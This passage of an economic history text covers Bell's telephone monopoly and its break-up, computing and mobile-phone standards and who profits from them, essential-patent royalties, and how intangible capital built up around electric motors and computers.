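Some of these low prices could not last. Exchanges cost more per subscriber as they grew, because switching calls became more complicated, and many independents had promised their cities fixed rates. By 1906 independents in St Louis, Cleveland and many other cities were asking for increases of 20 to 50 per cent. Part of the subscribers' gain had come from losses to the independents' investors.

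### Connecting some rivals and buying others

Until 1901 Bell refused to connect with almost all independent telephone companies, even in places where Bell had no exchange. Many independents did not want a connection either. When a company in Norwalk, Ohio, sued for access to Bell's lines, other Ohio independents urged it to drop the case. They served 75 small towns in the state and Bell served only 31, so a connection would have given away their main advantage.

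In 1901 Bell began to connect independent companies that did not compete with it directly, as long as they used Bell telephones and only Bell's long-distance lines. Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, dropped the requirement to use Bell telephones.

This put the remaining independents in a difficult position. Suppose the small network's 20 subscribers live in five villages of four people each. A village that leaves for the larger network gives up 16 outside contacts and gains 80. The next village then gives up only 12 and gains 84. At the start of 1907, Bell's network included 25 per cent of the telephones owned by independents that did not compete with it. Three years later, it included 81 per cent.

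The United States Telephone Company, which ran independent long-distance lines in Ohio and nearby states, tried to hold its network together by signing local companies to 99-year exclusive contracts. In 1909 an Ohio court ruled the contracts monopolistic. Local companies could then connect with anyone, which mainly helped Bell because it had the network they most wanted to join. Bell also cut its long-distance prices in parts of Ohio. Its traffic rose by 53 per cent while its revenue fell by only 12 per cent, and the United States Telephone Company's president soon arranged to sell the business.

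Bell bought many of its direct competitors. Between the start of 1907 and October 1913, the share of Bell exchanges in towns of 5,000 or more that faced a rival fell from 59 to 37 per cent. The federal government began an antitrust case, and in December 1913 AT&T's vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general offering to sell the company's controlling stake in Western Union, stop buying competing exchanges, and open its long-distance lines to independents.

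The Kingsbury Commitment did little to connect Bell's network with those of the independents. It applied only to exchanges more than 50 miles apart, although about 95 per cent of calls covered shorter distances. The independents' customers had to pay an extra 10 cents a call, and Bell's customers still could not call them.

The ban on acquisitions lasted longer, but many customers were tired of having two systems. In Louisville, Kentucky, in 1910, more than three quarters of banks, hotels and railways subscribed to both companies, compared with 9 per cent of homes. If each company charged $5 a month and a merged company charged $6, a hotel with two subscriptions would save $4, but a household with one would pay $1 more. Businesses and professionals pushed hardest for mergers. In 1917, 63 per cent of Kentucky's voters supported a constitutional amendment to allow them.

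Cities could have ordered the two companies to connect instead, but an engineer in Los Angeles estimated that connecting them would cost about a third of both companies' yearly revenue. The Justice Department let Bell and the independents trade territories, leaving each with local monopolies, and in 1921 Congress legalised mergers that federal regulators approved. Figures in History of Computer Communications show that AT&T bought about 1.7 million telephones between 1912 and 1934 and sold 0.4 million.

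### What decided the outcome

Mueller argues that superior long-distance technology contributed little to Bell's victory, though some accounts credit it. He notes that few people made long-distance calls and that AT&T's president admitted in 1903 that the company held no controlling patents on the equipment. The independent company in Los Angeles had no lines out of the state but kept about half of the city's subscribers. In Middletown, New York, the independent's 400 customers went to Bell's office to call distant cities.

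In *Preying for Monopoly*, Weiman and Levin (1994) attribute Southern Bell's monopoly to predatory tactics. They found that between 1894 and 1912 the company priced below cost when a rival entered, so even rivals that survived could not afford to expand. It also built long-distance lines ahead of demand, which isolated independent companies in small towns and forced them to merge on terms that suited Bell.

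Mueller doubts that price wars achieved much. Bell usually had higher costs than its rivals, and its president wrote in 1902 that cutting prices had rarely worked. At the end of 1913, Bell still faced competitors in 1,234 towns and cities. *Competition in a Network Industry* (1994) suggests that Bell could still have won because regulation and the difficulty of raising money stopped its rivals from entering every market at once, so Bell could cover its losses in some cities with profits from others. Bell does not seem to have used low prices to keep rivals from entering. *AT&T's Strategic Response to Competition* (Nix and Gabel, 1993) attributes this to the earlier experience of Bell's managers.

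Part of the disagreement is about whether the long-distance lines were predatory. Lines that would never pay for themselves while a rival survived look predatory, but they also gave customers more people to call, which is how unconnected networks compete. Weiman and Levin's explanation may fit the South better than the rest of the country, since competition there declined after 1898 while it spread elsewhere. In Los Angeles and Louisville, the independents were still strong when officials and voters chose a single system.

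Nationally, Bell's offer to connect some independents and not others seems to have mattered most, because it broke up the only network that could have matched Bell's. State regulators then made the monopoly hard to challenge. In Ohio they stopped a new company from serving the village of New Washington, although the company offered lower prices and had the village government's support.

### Who paid under the monopoly

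In 1974 Bell still had more than 85 per cent of local service, 85 per cent of long-distance service and 82 per cent of the equipment market, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). States regulated local prices, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which Congress created in 1934, regulated calls between states.

A telephone line carries both local and long-distance calls, so regulators had to decide how to split its cost between them. From the 1950s they charged a growing part of the cost to long-distance calls, and from 1970 their formula in effect counted each minute of interstate calling three times. The average home's monthly payment for telephone service fell from $14.70 in 1965 to $8.60 in 1980, in 1980 dollars. Long-distance users, especially large businesses, paid for much of this reduction. Mueller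 points out that the share of homes with telephones had already grown steadily without this subsidy from 1920 to 1950, apart from a few years of the Depression. The subsidy therefore mostly moved money from one group of customers to another.

The subsidy also made long-distance service attractive to new companies, which could easily undercut Bell if they did not have to help pay for local lines.

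### Carterfone and the break-up

Bell did not let customers attach equipment that it had not supplied. Thomas Carter sold a device, the Carterfone, that let people with two-way radios talk to people on the telephone. The user put an ordinary telephone handset into a cradle, which passed the sound to and from the radio. In 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could use such devices as long as they did not harm the network. Bell then made customers who connected their own equipment rent a protective device from it, until the FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards in the 1970s.

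Competitors kept complaining, and in 1974 the government sued AT&T, accusing Bell's local companies of refusing to connect rival equipment and long-distance services and of buying most of their equipment from Bell's own Western Electric. AT&T agreed to settle in January 1982, and the break-up took effect two years later. AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which had assets of about $115 billion, three quarters of the Bell System's total, according to American Heritage's *Breaking Connection*. These were combined into seven regional companies, which had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their customers and could not make equipment. In return, AT&T was freed from the limits on its business that it had accepted in 1956.

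Rival equipment makers could now sell to the local companies, something the free patent licences of 1956 had not achieved. Western Electric's share of those companies' purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Long-distance users gained from competition between carriers, while local subscribers lost part of their subsidy as regulators moved some costs to a fixed monthly charge.

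### Innovation after the break-up

Many people feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer measured the break-up's effect on innovation using the Patent Office's detailed classification of technologies. They counted a group of technologies as telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. This gave them 232 groups, which they compared with 6,144 others in the same 75 broader categories.

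Patents by American inventors followed almost the same trend in the two sets until 1982. From then until 1990, patents in Bell's fields were 19 per cent higher than the comparison suggests they would have been, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 per cent. That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 per cent of all patents by American inventors. Their average quality did not fall and research spending in the industry rose, so companies were probably not just filing more patents for the same work.

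The increase came from other companies. To estimate what Bell would have done without the break-up, Watzinger and Schnitzer combined the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric in proportions that matched Bell's patenting before 1982. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, or 24 per cent fewer. But they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations.

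The estimate for Bell is less certain than the one for the whole industry. IBM makes up almost half of the comparison group used to estimate the effect on Bell's total patents, and the government dropped its own antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If IBM patented more as a result, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline. The industry estimate could also be too high if some inventors moved into telecommunications from the fields used for comparison.

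Bell's control had held back some of the company's own inventions. A Bell Labs engineer developed an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it secret because they thought people would make fewer calls if they feared being recorded.

About 63 per cent of the extra patents came from companies that had patented before 1981, and most of those had worked in the same technical field. They already had much of the knowledge they needed to compete with Bell, but Bell controlled their access to most telephone customers until the break-up.

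## Standards in computing and mobile phones

Bell could decide which equipment connected to its network because it owned the lines. Microsoft did not own the computers that ran its software, but it earned much higher margins than the companies that made them because it controlled a standard, a specification that lets different firms' parts work together. A standard is open if anyone may use it and proprietary if one firm controls it.

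Suppose a computer consists of a machine and an operating system, the software that runs all the other programs. Ten firms can make the machine for 500, and competition keeps the price there, so they earn no rent. One firm owns the operating system that most programs need. A buyer would pay up to 1,000 for a computer that runs those programs, and up to 600 for one with a free operating system that runs few of them. The free system would leave the buyer 100 better off, so the owner of the popular system can charge up to 400 for a copy that costs almost nothing to make.

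A popular operating system need not be better than a free one. Buyers want it for its programs, and programmers write for it because it has the most buyers, a network effect like the one in telephone service. Its owner can keep charging for it only while no other system runs the same programs, so the interface between the system and its programs is worth more than any of the hardware.

### IBM's family of computers

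Before 1964, a customer that outgrew an IBM computer often had to rewrite its programs for the next one. That year IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that ran the same programs. Customers could then move to a larger machine easily, but only if they stayed with IBM.

The common design also helped IBM's rivals. By the late 1960s other firms were selling disk and tape drives that plugged into a System/360 and cost less than IBM's. In 1975 Gene Amdahl, one of the System/360's main designers, began selling whole computers that ran IBM's software. IBM responded by cutting prices and changing how its parts connected.

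IBM had always included software and support in the price of its computers, so independent software firms had to compete with programs that seemed free. In January 1969 the government brought an antitrust case against IBM. That June, IBM announced that it would charge separately for many of its programs and services, and it cut equipment prices by 3 per cent to compensate. The basic operating system stayed free. Customers now had a reason to compare IBM's prices for other programs with those of independent firms, which helped a separate software industry grow.

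### How IBM lost the personal computer

In 1980 IBM wanted to start selling a personal computer within about a year, so a small team in Florida assembled one mostly from other companies' parts. Intel supplied the processor and Microsoft supplied the operating system. IBM published the technical details so that other firms could write programs and make add-on cards, but it kept control of the BIOS, a small program, stored on a chip, that linked the operating system to the hardware. Microsoft kept the right to sell its operating system to other computer makers.

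The IBM PC went on sale in August 1981 and soon became the usual office computer. IBM's PC business grew to $4 billion and would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own, according to *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012).

IBM's control did not last. In 1982 Compaq announced a portable computer with a BIOS that its engineers had written without copying IBM's, and by 1984 any manufacturer could buy a compatible BIOS ready-made. Manufacturers of compatible computers now needed Microsoft's operating system and an Intel-type processor, but nothing from IBM.

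IBM had insisted that Intel license other firms to make its early processors, so that IBM would not depend on a single supplier. Intel stopped licensing them with its 386 processor, introduced in 1985. In 1986 Compaq sold a 386 computer before IBM did. Compaq's machine ran customers' existing programs, so they did not need to wait for IBM.

In 1987 IBM tried to regain control with a new line of computers whose add-on cards used a proprietary connection, and it asked competitors to pay royalties to use it. Most of them kept using the old connection, and in 1988 a group led by Compaq agreed on an improved version that still accepted customers' existing cards. In 1990 Microsoft released a very successful version of Windows, and programmers began to write for it instead of the older operating system, which Microsoft also owned.

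Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, argue that computer platforms compete with each other more than computer firms do. A platform is a set of parts that work together, such as a processor, an operating system and the programs written for them. Customers had spent money on programs and training for IBM-compatible computers, so they stayed with the platform even when they stopped buying from IBM. Several firms each controlled an important part of the platform and could compete to lead it, which Bresnahan and Greenstein call divided technical leadership. IBM had controlled all the main parts of the System/360, so no supplier could take it over.

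Bresnahan and Greenstein also explain why the PC eventually hurt IBM's older business. Firms that competed directly with IBM's large computers had mostly failed. PCs began in a new market of people who had never had their own computer, and IBM's large customers had little reason to see them as substitutes. By the 1990s, networks of PCs could do some of the work of larger machines.

IBM first ran the PC business as a separate division and later brought it back into the main organisation. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that the division could not behave like an independent company because it shared assets, such as IBM's reputation, with the mainframe business. The two businesses needed to use that reputation differently, and the resulting conflicts led the PC division into strategic mistakes. This could explain why IBM failed to win back control, but IBM had already given up the most valuable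 right in its agreement with Microsoft, so other manufacturers could have bought Microsoft's operating system even if IBM's managers had never disagreed.

IBM eventually sold its PC business, which was losing money, to the Chinese company Lenovo. By then Microsoft had over 90 per cent of its market and Intel had 80 per cent of its own, while no computer maker had even 20 per cent. Buyers gained from competition between the computer makers. *The Impact of Competition on Technology Adoption* found that PC makers adopted new technology more often than Apple and that the prices of their models fell faster after release. In the paper's model, competition accounts for most of the difference.

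### Who earned what from a notebook

Computer makers keep the prices they pay for parts secret, so Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, in *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?*, used reports by analysts who take products apart and estimate what each part cost. One was a 2005 Hewlett-Packard (HP) notebook that sold for $1,399. They estimated that distributors took 5 per cent of the price and shops 10 per cent, which left HP with $1,189. The parts, software and assembly cost $856, so HP made a gross profit of $333.

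HP also had to pay for research, marketing and management. Across the whole company, it kept only 4 per cent of its sales as operating profit, the amount left after these costs. Intel kept 31.1 per cent and Microsoft 36.6 per cent. The table applies these margins to the notebook in a rough calculation that treats all the software as Microsoft's and all the processor chips as Intel's.

| Company | Received per notebook | Gross profit | Operating profit |
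|---|---|---|---|
| HP | $1,189 | $333 | $48 |
| Intel | $231 | $137 | $72 |
| Microsoft | $103 | $87 | $38 |

Intel and Microsoft together made about $110 from each of HP's notebooks after overheads, more than twice as much as HP made. A company's profit on one product can differ a lot from its average, but the gap is large enough that better data would probably still put Intel and Microsoft ahead.

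Researchers disagree about whether this hurt customers. The notebook needed inputs from two firms that each had little competition. In the example of the hundred cotton mills, that situation led to higher prices than a single owner would charge. Teece argues that this didn't matter in practice, because competition between computer makers pushed down the price of the finished product. Dedrick and colleagues say that Intel's and Microsoft's prices helped keep notebooks too expensive for most of the world, which led manufacturers to develop simpler machines for a few hundred dollars. Teece's argument seems incomplete, because competition between computer makers did not remove Intel's and Microsoft's rents.

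### The iPod and the iPhone

Apple kept control of the interfaces in the iPod, its portable music player. A 2005 model sold for $299, of which distributors took an estimated $30 and shops $45. Apple received the remaining $224 and paid $144 for parts and assembly, leaving a gross profit of $80, or 36 per cent of what it received.

*Who Profits from Innovation in Global Value Chains?* (Dedrick, 2012) breaks down the $144. The most expensive part was Toshiba's hard drive, at about $73, but Toshiba's gross profit on it was only about $19. Assembly in China cost less than $4. Many firms could assemble music players, and Apple could change suppliers when it designed a new model.

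PortalPlayer, a small American company, made the iPod's main control chip and had an operating margin of 20 per cent in 2005. PortalPlayer made 93 per cent of its sales to Apple's subcontractors. In 2006 Apple began designing iPods without PortalPlayer's chips, and the chip company Nvidia soon bought the struggling firm. The iPod needed a control chip just as a notebook needed a processor, but Apple wrote the iPod's software, so its customers did not know or care whose chip ran it.

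Apple also made it inconvenient for customers to switch to other players. Songs bought from its online music shop had copy protection that Apple refused to license to other manufacturers, and speakers and other accessories that used the iPod's special connector did not fit other players. From 2005, makers of those accessories had to pay Apple a royalty. Patents mattered less, and Apple itself paid another music player company, Creative Technology, $100 million to settle a claim over the iPod's user interface.

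We should not attribute all of Apple's profit to control of interfaces. Customers could fill an iPod with songs from their own CDs, and Apple reportedly spent $200 million on advertising in the first four years, far more than its rivals. Dedrick and colleagues note that the gap between gross margins on iPods and notebooks, about 9 percentage points, is small compared with the normal variation between electronics firms. They add that Teece was wrong in 1986 to predict that low-cost manufacturers would collect most of the profits if American firms only designed products, because manufacturing turned out to be a generic asset in this industry.

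Apple earned even more from the iPhone. *Smartphones* (2017), a study by the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization, estimates that Apple kept 42 per cent of the retail price of an iPhone 7, several times what all its component suppliers kept together. Samsung kept about 34 per cent of the price of its Galaxy S7, and Huawei 42 per cent of the price of its P9.

Huawei's share is surprising, because the P9 used Google's Android operating system. Unlike Microsoft, Google did not charge phone makers for its operating system, so Huawei had no equivalent of the $103 that HP paid for software. The shares also have to cover research, marketing and management. Huawei spent 15 per cent of its revenue on research and development and Apple spent 3.5 per cent, so Apple had much more left over. In 2016 iPhones sold for $690 on average and Android phones for $214. Dedrick and Kraemer found in *Intangible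 assets and value capture in global value chains* that Apple captured most of the industry's profits with only about 15 per cent of smartphone sales.

### When nobody owns the standard

No company owns the basic protocols of the internet, the rules that computers follow to exchange data. Researchers funded by the US Defense Department designed them in the 1970s, and anyone could use them without paying. In 1993 CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the World Wide Web, also gave up its rights to the web's software. The inventors got salaries and recognition but no royalties. A shop that set up a website could reach every internet user without anyone's permission. In 1900, by contrast, an independent telephone company could not reach Bell's subscribers even if it offered to pay.

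Microsoft saw the web as a threat, because programs that ran in a web browser might work equally well on any operating system. It built up a separate engineering group of more than 4,000 people, gave its browser away with Windows, and overtook Netscape, the previous market leader. It later merged the group back into the company. Bresnahan and colleagues conclude that Microsoft won the browser market but gave up profitable opportunities on the internet, because it managed the new business to suit the old one.

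Microsoft would also have struggled to collect rents from its browser. All browsers used the same open protocols, so a website that worked in Microsoft's browser generally worked in others too. If Microsoft had charged for access, users could have switched browsers and kept using the same websites.

Open protocols made it cheap to publish a website, so there were soon too many to navigate without help. Google's search engine solved this problem, and Google sold advertisements next to the results. Many businesses depended on Google to be found, even though it did not own the web. Teece explains that Google can afford to subsidise Android because phones bring it more searches.

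Google also had to pay for access to users. It paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to evidence in an American antitrust case. In 2024 the judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly through such agreements. The payments suggest that controlling the device was valuable, since Apple could collect part of the profit from searches without running a search engine.

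App stores gave the owners of phone operating systems another source of income. When Apple opened its App Store in 2008, it kept 30 per cent of the price of each app and decided which apps to allow. Software firms had usually been able to sell Windows programs directly to customers without giving Microsoft a share. Even an app that sends all its data over the internet's open protocols needs Apple's approval to get onto an iPhone. In the first quarter of 2016 Apple's services, mostly app sales, brought in $5.99 billion, or nearly 12 per cent of its revenue.

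Open protocols let newcomers such as Google grow without paying the owner of an older network, but did not stop them from becoming bottlenecks themselves.

### Patents that every phone needs

A phone has to work with networks and devices that other companies built, so phone makers follow shared standards such as 4G and Wi-Fi. Engineers from competing companies meet in standards organisations to compare technologies and agree on a design. Unlike the internet's basic protocols, these standards include many patented inventions. A patent is essential to a standard if no product can follow the standard without using the patented invention. About a dozen companies, including Qualcomm, Ericsson and Nokia, hold most of the important essential patents in mobile communications.

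Suppose the engineers can choose between a patented method and a free one, and the patented method makes each phone worth $1 more. Before they choose, the owner can't charge more than $1, because the engineers would pick the free method. Once companies have built networks and phones around the patented method, replacing it might cost $20 a phone. The owner could then demand almost $20, which economists call hold-up.

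To prevent hold-up, most standards organisations ask patent owners to promise to license their patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The organisations leave the companies to negotiate the price, and if the companies can't agree, a court may have to decide what is fair.

Critics of patent owners worry about hold-up and about the combined royalties on each phone. If twelve owners each ask for 2.5 per cent of a phone's price, the total is 30 per cent. In 2014 a lawyer at Intel and two outside lawyers added up known royalty demands and got more than $120 on a $400 phone. Intel made phone chips, so it had an interest in low royalties, and many companies pay less than owners first ask for.

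Some patent holders have demanded excessive royalties. Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25 per cent of the price of products that used its Wi-Fi and video patents, which Microsoft said would cost $4 billion a year. In 2013 an American judge decided that a fair royalty was about $1.8 million a year.

Teece argues that the opposite problem, which he calls hold-out, is more common. A phone maker can read the published standard and use the patented inventions without a licence. The patent owner then has to discover the infringement, negotiate and perhaps sue. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2006, American courts have rarely ordered infringers to stop selling their products, so a phone maker that loses may end up paying little more than a licence would have cost. Teece also says that hold-up "is never observed". The Motorola case makes that hard to accept if an excessive demand counts as hold-up,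 although Motorola did not get the money.

Teece also disputes the idea that technologies are valuable only because a standard includes them. Each generation of mobile technology takes more than ten years and billions of dollars of research. For 3G, the engineers chose a technology that only Qualcomm had promoted at first, because it used radio frequencies much more efficiently than the alternative. If courts treat the choice as arbitrary and set low royalties, Teece expects companies to invest less in the next generation.

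The main evidence that inventors are underpaid is that core communications technologies brought in about $40 billion in 2014, only 1.2 per cent of the mobile industry's $3.3 trillion in revenue. But that total includes network operators' revenue and app sales. Phone components, manufacturing and retail came to about $1.2 trillion, so royalties were about 3 per cent of spending on phones. If manufacturers' revenue of $450 billion already includes the cost of components and licences, royalties were closer to 9 per cent of it.

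WIPO puts licences for essential patents at 11 to 12 per cent of the cost of making a phone. For the iPhone 7 this is about 5 per cent of the retail price, far less than Apple's 42 per cent share. WIPO could not see the contracts, so it used a standard rate rather than what each company paid. Qualcomm alone has typically charged up to 5 per cent of a phone's price, but only on the first $400, so its royalty is at most $20. An American judge found its royalties unreasonably high in 2019, but an appeals court overturned the ruling the next year.

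These estimates can't settle the argument, because the two sides measure fairness differently. Suppose a patented technology makes each phone worth $100 more, and the best alternative would have added $97. A $10 royalty gives the inventor only a tenth of the benefit, which looks low by Teece's measure. Critics of hold-up instead compare the royalty with the $3 that the invention added over the alternative, and $10 is more than three times that amount.

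Courts can rarely tell what the alternative would have added, because nobody built a network with it. Galetovic and Haber (2019), in *SEP Royalties*, argue that courts should instead rely on the royalties that patent owners actually charge. This approach is more practical, but if hold-up has already raised those royalties, courts that copy them will keep them high.

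## Reorganised workplaces and software capital

A firm that buys computers or electric motors also has to reorganise its work around them, which usually means training staff, adapting software and changing who makes which decisions. A phone maker can license every patent it needs, but no supplier sells all of these changes ready-made. Economists count what the firm builds as intangible capital. Like a machine, it is useful and costs money, but the firm can rarely sell it. American factories took about forty years to build the intangible capital that went with the electric motor.

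### From shafts to separate motors

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or waterwheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' reports from the time to trace how this arrangement disappeared. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

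Manufacturers began using electric motors in 1883. At first most of them replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors and kept the existing shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which a motor and a short shaft served each group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors. Factories could now stop a group when they didn't need it, and they typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal.

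Fuel was such a small expense for most factories that saving it lowered production costs by less than 1 per cent. The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own electric motor. A factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the belts had been, and add a new wing without rehanging shafts. Its buildings no longer had to carry heavy shafts, so they could be light and single-storey, with materials moving through in a line.

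The engineer F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that switching to electric motors often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. His figures came from manufacturers who had chosen to switch and were pleased with the result, so the typical factory probably gained less. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have switched even if motors "required several times the power" of shafts and belts.

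Electric motors provided 25 per cent of the power for factory machinery in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and about 80 per cent by 1930. Unit drive became the most common arrangement only in the 1920s.

### Why it took so long

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David suggested why computers had not yet raised productivity much. Redesigning factories around electricity had taken decades, and redesigning offices around computers might too.

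David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay mainly to old factories that still worked. An owner with a sound steam engine and sound shafts would have had to scrap them, much as millers who switched to steam had to abandon their dams. Cheap electricity from power companies also became available only after about 1914. Devine adds that toolmakers were slow to adapt. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had redesigned only 30 per cent of their products to take a motor. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. In 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for some purposes.

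For about thirty years, manufacturing output grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. David and Wright think such a broad improvement must have had common causes. They name electricity and the end of mass immigration, which made labour expensive and gave firms a reason to keep and train their workers. We therefore can't credit factory redesign with the whole improvement.

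Factory owners had trouble keeping the gains from redesign to themselves. Anyone who walked through a rival's single-storey plant could see how it worked, and Ford explained its assembly line to other manufacturers, who copied it quickly. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to factories and advised them free of charge, because it made its money on the electricity. Since the methods spread so quickly, manufacturers probably had to pass much of the saving on to customers once their competitors had reorganised too, but nobody recorded how the savings were split.

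### Computers and the work around them

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, looked for a similar reorganisation in American firms that used computers. They combined data on each firm's computers, its workers' skills and how it organised work. Firms that used computers more tended to give ordinary workers broader jobs, let them make more decisions and organise them into teams that managed themselves. These firms also employed more skilled workers.

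The researchers conclude that computers and the new way of working are complements, meaning each is worth more when used with the other. For example, a screen that shows a shop assistant what is in stock is of limited use if only head office may place orders. The evidence doesn't fully rule out that well-run firms simply did more of everything, including buying computers.

Investors seemed to value the combination highly. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002) estimated in *Intangible Assets* that each dollar of computers a firm owned went with roughly ten dollars of stock market value, compared with about one for a dollar of ordinary machinery. The other nine dollars probably reflect training, software and new procedures that came with the computer and do not appear in the firm's accounts. If a computer alone were worth ten times its price, firms would have kept buying more until the gap closed.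 *Beyond computation*, an earlier article by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, more cautiously suggests that the full stock of capital associated with computers could be at least five times what the statistics show.

If this explanation is correct, a high share price does not mean that shareholders received a windfall. A firm that spent one dollar on computers and nine on reorganisation, and is now worth ten dollars more, has only got its money back.

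### The productivity J-curve

Statisticians count a new machine as investment, but they usually do not count the time staff spend learning to use it. This can make productivity look worse when firms adopt a new technology and better later.

Suppose a firm employs labour and capital costing 100 a year and sells goods worth 100. For one year it moves a fifth of its staff and equipment onto setting up a new computer system, so it sells goods worth only 80. In later years the system lets it sell 106. The 20 in sales that the firm gave up was an investment in the system, and it costs 3 a year in interest and wear, but it was never recorded as capital.

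| Stage | Goods sold | Recorded inputs | Recorded productivity | Actual productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Setting up | 80 | 100 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Afterwards | 106 | 100 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

In the second row the firm really produced 100, of which 80 was goods and 20 was new procedures and skills. In the third row its inputs were really 103. Recorded productivity falls too far and then rises too far. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of it dips before it climbs above its starting point. When they included the intangible capital that went with computers and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 per cent higher than official figures showed.

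The dip on the graph is partly a measurement error, but the firm really does lose 20 in sales and has to find the money to cover it. Banks are reluctant to lend against staff training because they can't seize it if the firm fails. Firms with plenty of cash are therefore better placed to reorganise, even if a smaller rival would gain just as much.

### Why adoption costs differ

Co-invention is economists' term for the new processes and products that users of a technology have to devise themselves. Its cost varies a lot between technologies. A factory that switched from a waterwheel to a steam engine kept its shafts and belts, so it had little to redesign inside. Factories got the full benefit of electric motors only after a redesign.

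Agrawal and colleagues argue that adoption also depends on what each technology makes cheaper. Their first example is the internet, drawn from a study of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000. Workplaces in large cities were more likely to use complicated systems for managing customers or supplies, probably because the cities had more people who could set them up. Email and web browsing needed little expertise, and workplaces in small towns and rural areas were slightly more likely to use them. Cheap communication was worth more to firms far from their customers and suppliers.

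Computerised medical records can raise hospitals' costs when expertise is missing. Larger hospitals, and hospitals in cities with many health IT workers, eventually cut their costs after adopting the records. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption, with little benefit.

AI adds another difficulty. Agrawal and colleagues see it as a technology for making predictions, and better predictions can create conflict between people in the same organisation. They build an example on a study in which Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained an AI on 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital. The AI predicted heart attacks better than the doctors did.

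A doctor who suspects a heart attack can order a stress test for about $4,000, or go straight to cardiac catheterisation, a more invasive and definitive procedure, for about $28,000. The doctor and the hospital's managers both prefer to start with the stress test if the chance of a heart attack is 15 per cent, and to skip it if the chance is 99 per cent. They would disagree about patients with a 50 per cent chance, whom a better AI might identify. In Agrawal and colleagues' illustrative figures, starting with the stress test for these patients is worth about $3,500 more to the doctor, who counts the patient's interests, while the hospital earns about $700 more by skipping it. The managers could stop offering the stress test, but the doctors would probably resist. To avoid the argument, the managers might not use the AI, although it would help patients.

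The figures are invented, and hospital staff are unusually independent, but the example shows why a firm can buy an accurate model cheaply and still pay a lot to use it.

### Who owns the software capital

Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, tried to measure how much of this intangible capital each American firm had. They used LinkedIn profiles to track how many IT workers each firm employed between 1990 and 2016, then estimated how much of the firm's stock market value was associated with its IT workforce, after accounting for its other assets.

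Share prices also rise when investors become more optimistic, so the researchers had to separate the amount of capital from its price. They assumed that the faster a firm expands its capital, the more each addition costs to install, and that firms expand until this cost equals what investors will pay. Suppose a firm starts with 100 units of capital worth 1 each, and investors later value its capital at 132. If expanding by 10 per cent raises the cost of the last unit to 1.20, the firm must now have 110 units worth 1.20 each. The amount of capital has grown by 10 per cent and its value by 32 per cent.

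By this method, the price of digital capital peaked around 2000, during the boom in internet shares, and then fell. Its quantity rose fairly steadily, and by 2016 it was about 20 to 25 per cent as large as the firms' physical capital. Most of the increase went to the tenth of firms with the highest market value, which Tambe and colleagues call superstar firms. Factories and equipment were much less concentrated. Firms with more digital capital were more productive, but only about three years later, as the J-curve would suggest.

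The method is weak here because it assumes that markets are competitive. If a firm with many IT workers earns high profits because it has few rivals, its share price will include those profits and the method will count them as capital. The study also defines superstar firms by market value, and market value helps determine how much digital capital it assigns to them. Some of the concentration it finds is therefore likely to come from the method.

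### Software and large firms

Like steam engines, software favours large firms, because software costs a lot to write or install but almost nothing to use again. A retail chain can spread the upfront cost over far more sales than a single shop can.

French data fit this reasoning. Danial Lashkari, Arthur Bauer and Jocelyn Boussard found in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* that larger firms spent more on IT relative to their other costs. In Maarten De Ridder's model in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, firms that are especially good at using software cut their costs and undercut their rivals, so productivity rises at first. Other firms then have less reason to compete with them, and growth eventually slows.

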